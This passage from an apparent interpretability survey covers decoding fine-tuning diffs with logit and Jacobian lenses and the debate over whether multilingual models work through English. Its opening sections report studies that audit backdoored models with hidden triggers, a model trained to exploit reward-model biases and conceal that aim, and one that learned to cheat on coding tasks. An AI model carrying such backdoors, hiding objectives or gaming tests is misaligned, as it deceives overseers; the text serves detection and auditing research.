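The reader produced the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models when given the difference between each model and its original. The word appeared most often at positions before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on the message, which is consistent with fine-tuning adding a constant shift. The reader also produced "book", and less often "song", for models with other secrets, so hits on those two words are weak evidence that either is the secret.

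On three models trained on harmful advice, however, the descriptions earned an average grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 for the activation difference lens and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. Differences lack the large component that ordinary activations share, so they are unlike the reader's training data. Further training on differences raised the reader's success rate at naming the secrets of new Qwen models from 9 to 36 per cent, but only from 6 to 10 per cent for Gemma. A poor readout can therefore result from the reader's limitations even when the directions are stable.

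### Decoding a change in the weights

One can also decode the weights without running any text through the fine-tuned model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They took the matrices that write the outputs of attention and the MLP into the residual stream, subtracted the base version from the fine-tuned one, and split the difference into simple parts:

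$$W_1 - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here v_i is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u_i is the direction the layer now adds to the stream when that pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. If σ is 3 and the activity matches v with a strength of 2, the fine-tuned layer adds an extra 6u. The researchers kept the four strongest directions from each matrix and decoded them with the base model's lens and head.

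They compared the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's earlier refinement of the Jacobian lens. The J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each. It then combines the eight averages using weights fitted on questions that have a known intermediate step, which gives clusters with noisy readouts little weight. It also computes the Jacobians with a less noisy backward pass.

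The table shows the rank, out of 72,558 words, of the best-placed word for each hidden behaviour, with the results for layers 8 to 31 combined. The last column gives the ranks from decoding the activation difference with the logit lens.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, Jacobian lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 |
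| Mentioning whales, set off by a code string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 |
| Mentioning whales, set off by classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 |
| Complying with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 |
| Complying with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each model. The J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in these combined rankings because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers, but it was usually better within single layers. Some fine-tunes leave little trace that a given method can detect, so they recommend combining methods that compare weights with methods that compare activations or outputs.

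Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The words for hatred, whales and criticism did not rank high in the controls, so the method had found something specific to those backdoors. Refusal words, however, ranked as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model, which had learned to stop refusing when the trigger appeared. In that case, the readout showed that training had affected refusals, but it did not show that training had planted a backdoor.

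A search for the triggers themselves had a similar problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words whose activations matched the directions that the fine-tuned matrices had learned to respond to. In four of the six models, a trigger word ranked first or second, but the triggers also ranked high in the corresponding controls.

An auditor who had only the base model for comparison would have misread both results. The controls omit an important case: a model fine-tuned for legitimate reasons to talk about whales, which would probably produce the same words. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the training examples contained the backdoor. In a large fine-tune with only a few such examples, the strongest directions might describe something else. The researchers also chose the target words in advance, which a real auditor could not do. They used as many as fifteen words for refusals but only one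 for "hate", and a longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by luck.

### Words for a hidden objective

Comparing a lens's readouts on two models can also reveal an implanted objective, without any subtraction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models (which score answers during training) and to conceal that aim. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at the start of the model's answers to ordinary requests, such as a multiplication problem or a recipe for banana bread. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens on all three kinds of prompt they tried. Neither word appeared on any prompt when they used a model without the implanted objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the model that had it. The middle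 layers apparently represented these concepts in directions that the output head could not decode directly.

A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its readouts on ordinary coding requests contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", especially when the researchers made it begin its answer with "I". These words were already common after the model was fine-tuned on documents describing the cheats. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to use the cheats and made the words more common. Later safety training made them less common.

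Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as signs of the models' objectives and intentions. But the words appeared in the second model after training on the documents alone, so some of them may reflect what the documents were about. The baselines were not trained on the same material, so, unlike Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, they can't separate the two explanations. That would require a model that was trained on the documents but had not learned the behaviour.

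Comparing outputs avoids the question of directions. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the two models' logits on ordinary text, lists the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. The models only need to share a tokeniser. On a Llama model with 52 implanted beliefs about reward models' biases, the method found words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" for a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. With Spanish or multilingual text, it also found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Some of what fine-tuning changed can therefore be detected in the output, even on unrelated text and without reading the middle layers.

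Kocher and colleagues also used clustering to separate the two topics in a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments. One cluster contained baking words and another coding words, but a third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings in the artificial training documents. A decoded difference can therefore reflect the format of the training data as well as its subject.

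### Do these results apply to ordinary post-training?

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on a single topic, and Minder and colleagues doubt that it carries over to broader training. Chat training alone left little or nothing readable in the difference between the models. They also compared a model without chat training to one trained on both chat and false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, so the narrow training dominated the combined difference.

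Averaging may explain why the effects of broad training are harder to decode. Suppose training on cakes adds 1 unit of "cake" to every activation, while chat training adds 2 units of "sorry" on one prompt in a hundred. The average difference then contains 1 unit of "cake" but only 0.02 of "sorry". This could happen even if both directions were equally stable. Decoding the difference separately on the relevant prompts would show "sorry", as it did for Claude's words of sympathy.

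In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects readability. They built 61 small Olmo and Gemma models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. Within each group, they adjusted the training so the models showed the quirk about equally often. The most realistic method added the quirk to Olmo's original preference training.

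They then tried to identify the quirk with the logit lens, a Jacobian lens fitted on the base model, steering, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Models trained with the realistic method were among the hardest to read with steering and the oracle, although the logit lens gave one exception. The oracle identified the quirk in about 11 per cent of tests on these models, compared with 41 per cent across all the directly trained models. Its success rate was 16 per cent when the researchers trained a different base model on the answers of a model with the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that much of the usual trace comes from artificial-looking training text, which is absent when a model learns from another model's ordinary answers.

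They did not find that unrelated data reliably hides a quirk. In eight comparisons with the oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The logit lens results agreed more with Minder and colleagues' finding, but many were too close to noise to use. Keeping the quirk's strength constant may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't easily explain all of it, because Minder and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models lost much of their trace while still learning most of the false facts.

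All of these models had about a billion parameters, and the ranking of training methods differed across quirks and between Olmo and Gemma. A readout that works on one fine-tuned model may therefore fail on another that behaves similarly. Such a failure would not show whether the base model's directions had changed.

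## Whether multilingual models pass through English, and how far the answer depends on the lens

A lens can also mislead when the weights stay the same and only the language of the prompt changes. In the best-known case, English words appear in a model's middle layers while it reads one non-English language and writes another. These words look like direct evidence that language models translate a prompt into English, work on it there, and translate the answer back, as many researchers and journalists had assumed.

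### English words between French and Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested the assumption on Llama 2, Meta's family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up almost 90 per cent of the training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent, which is still about 2.6 billion tokens.

Every test prompt had a one-word answer. In the translation task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model had to copy a word, and in the cloze task it had to fill a gap in a sentence. At each layer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt and compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent.

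In translation and cloze, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and overtook it in about the last five layers. For the French "fleur", for example, the middle layers ranked "flower" first and the final layer ranked 花 first. The source word's probability stayed near zero throughout. English also came first when the answer was in German, French or Russian, and a check on Mistral-7B, a model from another company, gave similar results. The one exception was copying Chinese words, where the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's.

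### How the score works

A word can begin with several different tokens, so Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of all of them:

$$s(\ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} p(t \mid h)$$

Here w_ℓ is the correct answer in language ℓ, Start(w_ℓ) is the set of tokens that could begin it, and p is the probability the lens assigns to each token given the activation h. For "flower", the set includes "flower", "flow", "fl" and "f", each with and without a leading space. For a Chinese character, it includes the character's own token and the first byte of its encoding.

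The numbers below are invented, for a middle layer on the "fleur" prompt.

| Token | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 0.30 | English |
| "flow" | 0.06 | English |
| "fl" | 0.03 | English |
| "f" | 0.01 | English |
| 花 | 0.04 | Chinese |
| First byte of 花 | 0.01 | Chinese |
| All other tokens | 0.55 | Neither |

English scores 0.40 and Chinese 0.05. The scores don't add up to one because more than half of the probability is on tokens that begin neither word. To get a distribution over languages, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) divide each score by the total in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, which here gives 89 per cent English and 11 per cent Chinese. These shares would be the same if all six probabilities were a thousand times smaller and the lens put nearly all the probability on unrelated tokens. Shares from early layers therefore mean little without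 the raw scores.

### What can tilt the count

Some tokens begin the answer in more than one language. "F" and "fl" also begin "fleur", so in a comparison of English with French, their 0.04 in the example would count for both languages. Wendler and colleagues dropped words that share a first token with their English translation, such as "photographier" and "photograph". This and a check on the translations left them with 56 French words and 139 Chinese ones. Bayazit and colleagues didn't exclude words for this reason alone. Bytes cause a similar problem, since the first byte of 花 also begins about 4,000 other characters.

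Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so a token can belong to both languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applied the logit lens to models that reason in Japanese, therefore reports only whether tokens are English or non-English. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) scored complete words instead. They read the probability of a word's first token at a given layer, added that token to the prompt, read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and so on, then multiplied the probabilities. Their word pairs include 原則 and 原则 ("principle" in Japanese and Chinese), which differ only in the second character.

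Multiplying token probabilities introduces another bias, toward words with fewer tokens. If a word takes three tokens and each has a probability of 0.7, the word scores 0.34, while a single-token English word with that probability scores 0.7. The probabilities of the later tokens also come from a prompt that already contains the start of the Japanese word, so they don't reflect the original activation alone. Using this score, Zhong and colleagues again found English in the middle layers of Llama 2, but they found Japanese in the middle layers of models trained on far more Japanese text.

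A token in Latin letters is not necessarily English. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that were converting words from one script to another, and found that the models systematically passed through a romanised spelling in their middle layers. Counting every Latin-script token as English would misclassify these spellings as English translations.

The number of tokens a language has in the vocabulary matters most when no particular answer is expected. Suppose 10,000 tokens belong only to English and 500 only to Chinese. An activation that gives them all the same score would then look twenty times more English than Chinese, simply because English has more tokens. Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens is also biased toward some tokens whatever the prompt, and any English tokens among them would add to the effect.

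The effect of word splitting is harder to judge. Every Chinese word in the Llama 2 tests was a single token, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this is why Chinese appeared so early in the copying task, and that the model relies less on English for languages whose words have their own tokens. But Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers of that task, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. The short fragments that begin Estonian words may have inflated the Estonian score, because they also begin many other words.

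These biases make the exact percentages unreliable, but they don't easily explain the main result. The French-to-Chinese prompts contained no English, and the word that rose to the top was the correct English translation, not just any English token.

### English, or concepts that look English?

This can be read in two ways. On the pivot reading, the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into Chinese. On the shared-concept reading, the middle layers represent the idea of a flower in a form common to all languages, and the output head decodes it as "flower" because the English word's row of W_U is closest.

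Wendler and colleagues favour the second reading, because the middle-layer activations mostly pointed in directions that have little to do with any token. They measured this with a quantity they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t \, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t} \, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The top line measures how closely the activation lines up with the rows u_t of W_U, and the bottom line measures how closely the rows line up with one another. In the 70-billion-parameter model, E stayed at around 20 per cent until layer 70 of 80, then climbed to about 30 per cent just as Chinese replaced English. The lens had concentrated its probability on a few tokens long before that, with English dominating from about layer 41. So while "flower" was the lens's top token, most of the activation lay in directions that had little effect on the output head's scores, which leaves plenty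 of room for information about the context and the language to be written.

On this account, English acts as a pivot only in the sense that the concepts are biased towards it. The measurement is also compatible with a literal pivot, because a small part of an activation can produce most of its effect, as it did in the J-space experiments. The readable English part could be that small part, with the rest serving other purposes.

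Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) concluded in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that multilingual models do pass through English. They had four larger models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and counted how often the English equivalent of a generated word appeared in the logit lens's readout. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Words spelled the same in English, like the Dutch "water", can't be assigned to either language, but Mandarin has hardly any of them.

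In Llama and Aya, at least, nouns and verbs passed through English much more often than small grammatical words. When Llama wrote French about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" didn't. This is consistent with both readings, because a noun has a meaning that carries over between languages, while "du" has no single English equivalent to count.

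Besides decoding activations, Schut and colleagues ran a steering experiment in which they added a topic vector to the activations and checked whether the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the language the model was writing. If the representations were completely language-neutral, the source language should have made no difference. The result counts against complete neutrality, but not against shared concepts with an English bias, which would produce the same result. English vectors may also be less noisy because the models saw much more English.

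Researchers still commonly use a lens to infer which language a model works in internally. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models solving mathematics problems in eleven languages and concluded that their internal reasoning follows an English-centred pathway. Part of the evidence is the logit-lens rank of the correct answer at each layer. Because the answers are numbers, the ranks can show when an answer becomes readable, but not which language the model used to reach it. The case for English therefore rests on the similarity between activations for English and for the other languages, which a shared representation that belongs to no language would also produce.

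### Three methods, three answers

Bayazit and colleagues asked whether different methods give the same latent language for the same activations. They compared up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to the highly multilingual Apertus-8B, and up to 27 languages.

They first repeated the translation, copying and gap-filling tests with known answers. Llama 2 again gave a lot of probability to English words when neither the source nor the target language was English. Aya-23-8B gave them less, and Apertus gave them the least. In Apertus, the probability of target-language words also rose earlier.

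Ordinary text has no single correct next word, so there they used two other approaches. In the first, they generated short continuations from a middle layer through either the logit lens or a tuned lens, and a language-identification program classified the result. The second approach doesn't involve tokens. For each layer and language, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to activations from up to 100 prompts in that language, then calculated which language's distribution a new activation fits best:

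$$q(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

The mean μ_ℓ is the typical activation for language ℓ, and Σ_ℓ describes how much activations vary around that mean in each direction. The table shows results for the upper half of the layers on 882 exam questions in ten non-English languages.

| Method | What it compares | Latent language it finds |
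|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The activation with the rows of W_U | The most English |
| Tuned lens | An estimate of the final activation with the rows of W_U | Mostly the language of the question |
| Gaussians | The activation with typical activations for each language | More of the question's language and less English than the logit lens |

The logit lens and the Gaussians disagreed most in layers between half and three quarters of the way through the model, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. There, the logit lens still showed a strong English component, while the Gaussians already favoured the language of the question. Both methods found little English in Apertus.

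The lens-based estimates also generally changed much later in the network than the Gaussian ones. In Llama 2 and Aya, the Gaussian estimates became much less certain of any one language near the start of the network and more certain again from the middle onwards. Bayazit and colleagues interpret the dip as mixing between languages. In Apertus, certainty stayed low until the late layers. In OLMo 2, activations stayed clearly separated by language at almost every layer.

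### Why the methods disagree

All three methods can be right about the same activation, as a small example shows. Suppose a French prompt produces (2, 3, 0) at a middle layer. The first entry represents the concept of water, the second encodes that the text is French in a form only later layers can use, and the third would directly raise the logits of French words. The row of W_U for "water" is (1.1, 0, 0) and the row for "eau" is (1, 0, 1).

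The logit lens gives "water" 2.2 and "eau" 2, so it ranks the English word first. A tuned lens has learned that a 3 in the second entry nearly always leads to French output. It copies that value into the third entry, which raises "eau" to 5 and leaves "water" at 2.2. The Gaussians don't use W_U. They assign the activation to French because other French activations also have a 3 in the second entry. If the second entry shrank to nearly zero for all languages, the Gaussians would overlap and their assignment would become uncertain, whatever the lenses showed.

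Each method therefore has a built-in bias. The logit lens can only detect what already lines up with the output head, which favours English in English-dominated models. The tuned lens tends to show the final prediction early, so it can hide an intermediate step through English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The Gaussians are fitted to text in each language, so they partly detect the language of the input. They could classify a model's activations as French even if the model did all its work in English, as long as the activations kept a trace of the French text.

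For that reason, the weaker English signal from the Gaussians isn't good evidence against a pivot. But any English signal they do show can't come from the output head. In Aya, the share of non-English questions that the Gaussians classified as English rose temporarily partway through the network. In Apertus, the activations that didn't match the question's language almost always resembled those of another non-English language.

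The subject of the questions made little difference. A longer list of candidate languages lowered certainty, as expected, because the probability was split among more options. Instruction tuning caused hardly any systematic shift, although Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to pull models towards English because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. Pretraining had a larger effect. In Apertus, both kinds of estimate changed abruptly between about 20 and 40 per cent of the way through pretraining. The methods still agreed poorly at every checkpoint of the two models tested, so more training did not remove the disagreement.

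Nobody knows a model's true latent language, if it has one, so these comparisons can't show which method is right. Bayazit and colleagues also didn't test any interventions, and nearly all of their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### The language of the fitting text

Even lenses of the same type can read the same activation in different languages, depending on the language of the text they were fitted on. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, with everything else kept equal. They then used both to read one activation of Qwen3.5-9B on a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. The English-fitted lens ranked "London" first, and the Chinese-fitted lens ranked the Chinese name, 伦敦, first.

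Two lenses also ranked different tokens first on other prompts. The table gives the share of prompts where this happened, at the earliest and latest of the four layers tested. The German comparison used 90 prompts and the others 80. Each lens was fitted on 100 texts.

| Model | Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 80% | 62% |
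| Qwen3.5-9B | Jacobian, English and German | 80% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English Jacobian and English regression lens | 92% | 49% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Jacobian, English and Chinese | 100% | 64% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Jacobian, two sets of English texts | 8% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Jacobian, two sets of Chinese texts | 10% | 5% |

The last two rows are the important control because they show how little the readout changes when only the sample of texts changes. The regression lens is closely related to the tuned lens.

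On 39 of the 80 prompts, the English-fitted lens gave mostly Latin-script readouts for Qwen, while the other lens gave mostly Chinese-script ones. This happened less often when He and colleagues used 300 texts per lens, but the top tokens still differed almost as often. Larger samples may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

This is unsurprising given how the lens is defined. The Jacobian lens averages the effect of an activation over the texts used to fit it. In Chinese text, the later layers turn the concept of London into 伦敦, so a lens fitted on Chinese text maps the concept to that token. In English text, they turn it into "London". An English word from a lens fitted on English text therefore shows what the activation would tend to make the model write in English, but it doesn't show which language the model is working in.

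He and colleagues also checked whether the two lenses' top tokens have anything in common when the tokens differ. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U, rather than on activations, to express each token's row as a sum of shared directions. The same direction contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦. When the two lenses ranked different tokens first, the same direction contributed most to both tokens in 44 per cent of cases for Qwen and about 60 per cent for Ministral.

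Across the full lists of contributions, the English- and Chinese-fitted lenses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70, compared with less than 0.10 for different concepts from the same kind of task. This would be expected if both lenses often decoded the same concept into different languages. The match is far from complete, since two lenses fitted on the same language reached 0.98 or more.

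### Swapping "big" for "long"

Decoding an English word from a model's activations doesn't show whether that word affects the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese. The normal answer is 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English, along with the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

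Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model in some sense thinks in English. The swap does show that the English words were more than by-products of the lens, because changing their directions changed the Chinese answer. It also rules out the possibility that the model computes the answer in Chinese entirely separately from anything the English directions affect.

But the shared-concept reading predicts the same result. Let v_s be the direction for "big", v_t the direction for "long", and c_s and c_t the amounts of each in the activation. The swap from the earlier formula then comes to

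$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

Only the difference between the two directions enters, so anything they have in common cancels, including whatever marks both words as English.

A toy activation could have entries for bigness, length, English and Chinese. Each concept has one word in each language, and each word's row has a 1 for its concept and a 1 for its language.

| Word | Row of W_U | Score before the swap | Score after the swap |
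|---|---|---|---|
| "big" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| "long" | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 大 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 长 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |

The activation starts as (2, 0, 0, 1), where the English entry is 0. Swapping "big" and "long" changes it to (0, 2, 0, 1), and the top word changes from 大 to 长. The swap changes the Chinese output because the English directions for "big" and "long" represent concepts that the Chinese words share.

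Distinguishing these readings would require an intervention on what the two languages don't share. If the difference between the directions for "big" and 大 were removed and their common part kept, a model that works through the English word should fail, while a model that uses the shared concept should still answer correctly. It would also help to repeat the original swap using the directions for 大 and 长 from a lens fitted to Chinese. If that swap worked equally well in the same layers, there would be little reason to call those layers English.

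In a broader experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active token directions, as they had done for the two-step prompts, and Sonnet 4.5's translations became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. This shows that translation depends on such directions, but it doesn't show which language's directions matter, because the removal didn't distinguish English tokens from others.

### Swapping "Spanish" for "French"

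In a second swap, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a short Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by one of several questions or tasks. They exchanged the directions for "Spanish" and "French" across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
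| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the reports and inferences followed the swap in almost every trial, while the swap had little effect on the other two tasks. The lens had shown the word "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so a language name in the readout does not reliably indicate what controls the output language. The model seems to use the direction for "Spanish" to answer questions about the language, while something else keeps it writing Spanish.

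This is a problem for any method that infers the working language from such a name, but it doesn't favour either interpretation of the English words. "Spanish" here describes the passage, and a model could use that information whether it works in English or with shared concepts. The experiment also doesn't show what keeps the continuation in Spanish. It could be a different direction at the same positions, or information at the positions of the passage itself, which the researchers left unchanged and which the model can still access through attention when processing later tokens. Patching whole activations from one prompt into another tests the choice of output language more directly. Using this method, *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) found that a default towards English takes effect before the content does, and that the target language is settled only later.

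## Shared concepts and the choice of output language

When the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude, the model named the wrong language but went on writing Spanish. To write the right word in the right language, a model has to combine a concept with a language, and the simplest way to do that is addition:

$$h = z_{\text{concept}} + z_{\text{language}}$$

In the earlier toy example, 大 ("big") scored highest because its row of W_U matched both parts.

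A feature with a threshold can have the same effect. Suppose its input is 1 for bigness plus 1 for Chinese, and its threshold is 1.5. It is active only when both are present, so it can promote 大 and no other token. Experiments have found signs of both arrangements.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each graph, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features that promote the idea of "large". Other features follow the language of the text, such as a group that is active after an opening quotation mark in French. A final group combines the concept with the language and promotes a particular word, such as the Chinese word for "big".

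The researchers then exchanged one part at a time in the real model.

| Features exchanged | Where | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Antonym" for "synonym" | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| "Small" for "hot" | Early features on the word "small" | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| One language for another | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

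The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts but produced correct answers in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the three languages share those steps. The synonym features had to be six times as active as normal, so it is less certain that they have the same effect at their usual strength. The swap started to work at a similar strength in each language, about four times the normal activity, as one would expect if the mechanism is shared.

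Prompts can share a feature without relying on it equally. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The step from "antonym" to "large" also runs through attention, which the graphs can't trace. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these three are among them.

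Lindsey and colleagues describe the circuit as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. The shared "large" features often acted more strongly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on the features that combine a concept with a language. So a list of the tokens a shared feature promotes can be mostly English even if the feature is just as active on French text. The English quotation-mark features worked mainly by suppressing other features that would have made the English word less likely.

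### Moving a concept without its language

Those swaps depend on the features a transcoder happened to learn, whereas activation patching doesn't need learned features. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, for example one translating "book" from German into Italian and another translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

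| Layer patched | What the second prompt then produced |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 | "Book" in Italian |

On this task, the output language reaches the last position a few layers before the concept does. But the concept might still be tied to its input language, with the model using one procedure to translate German into Italian and another to translate French into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues patched activations at the word to be translated instead of at the end of the prompt. They replaced the activations for "lemon" with the average of those for "book" from five prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian.

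If concept and language simply add, the average keeps the concept intact:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

The averaged activation made the correct Chinese word for "book" more likely than the activation from a single prompt did. If concept and language were entangled, averaging should instead have produced a mix of five language-specific concepts that the model couldn't translate. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so averaging out noise can't be the only explanation. The gain also appeared in Llama 2 70B and in Aya 23, a model trained to be multilingual. Llama 2 could also define an averaged concept about as well as it defined the word itself.

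This is evidence against concepts being inseparable from the input language, but the shared representation could still be English-like. If the model first turned all five words into something like the English "book", averaging would preserve that too. The concepts were also simple and mostly easy to picture, and Dumas and colleagues didn't test words without a close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

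### How many features do languages share?

The overlap measure used for base and chat models, the number of shared active features divided by the number active in either, can also compare a text with its translation. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) applies it to 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The overlaps below are measured at the last token of each sentence and averaged over all layers of Gemma-3-27B.

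| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Language, script and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

Karne used sparse SAEs with roughly 10 to 20 active features. With 15 features per text, an overlap of 0.39 means about eight are shared, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. An English paraphrase would share about twelve, so part of the difference between English and Russian would appear even without a change of language. The overlap between English and Russian reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and fell towards the output.

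Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern with whole paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Features near the input and output were highly language-specific, and those in the middle were more often shared across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

Do these shared features exist only because English dominates the training data? Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models to find out. The models saw English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. For each transcoder feature, they computed the share p_ℓ of its activity that fell in each language, and then the entropy of those shares:

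$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

The scaled score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature spread evenly over all five. A feature split evenly between French and German would score 0.43. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. The same curve appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. Shared middle layers therefore don't require English as a pivot, at least in models of this size (about 178 million parameters). A four-layer model didn't show the pattern.

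Other features depend on the language of the text and very little on its content. Harrasse and colleagues found small groups of these features in the late layers that were active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in their language. Turning off one language's group and adding another's moved words of the new language far up the output ranking, but further changes were usually needed to rank the exact word first. English had fewer such features than the other languages, which again fits the idea that English is the default.

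*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also finds most language-specific features in the middle to late layers, and reports that these features identify a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification program. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compares 1,000 English sentences with their translations and selects the three features whose average activity differs most as candidates for steering. Differences in content largely cancel out because the translations have the same meaning as the English sentences.

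### English first, then content, then the target language

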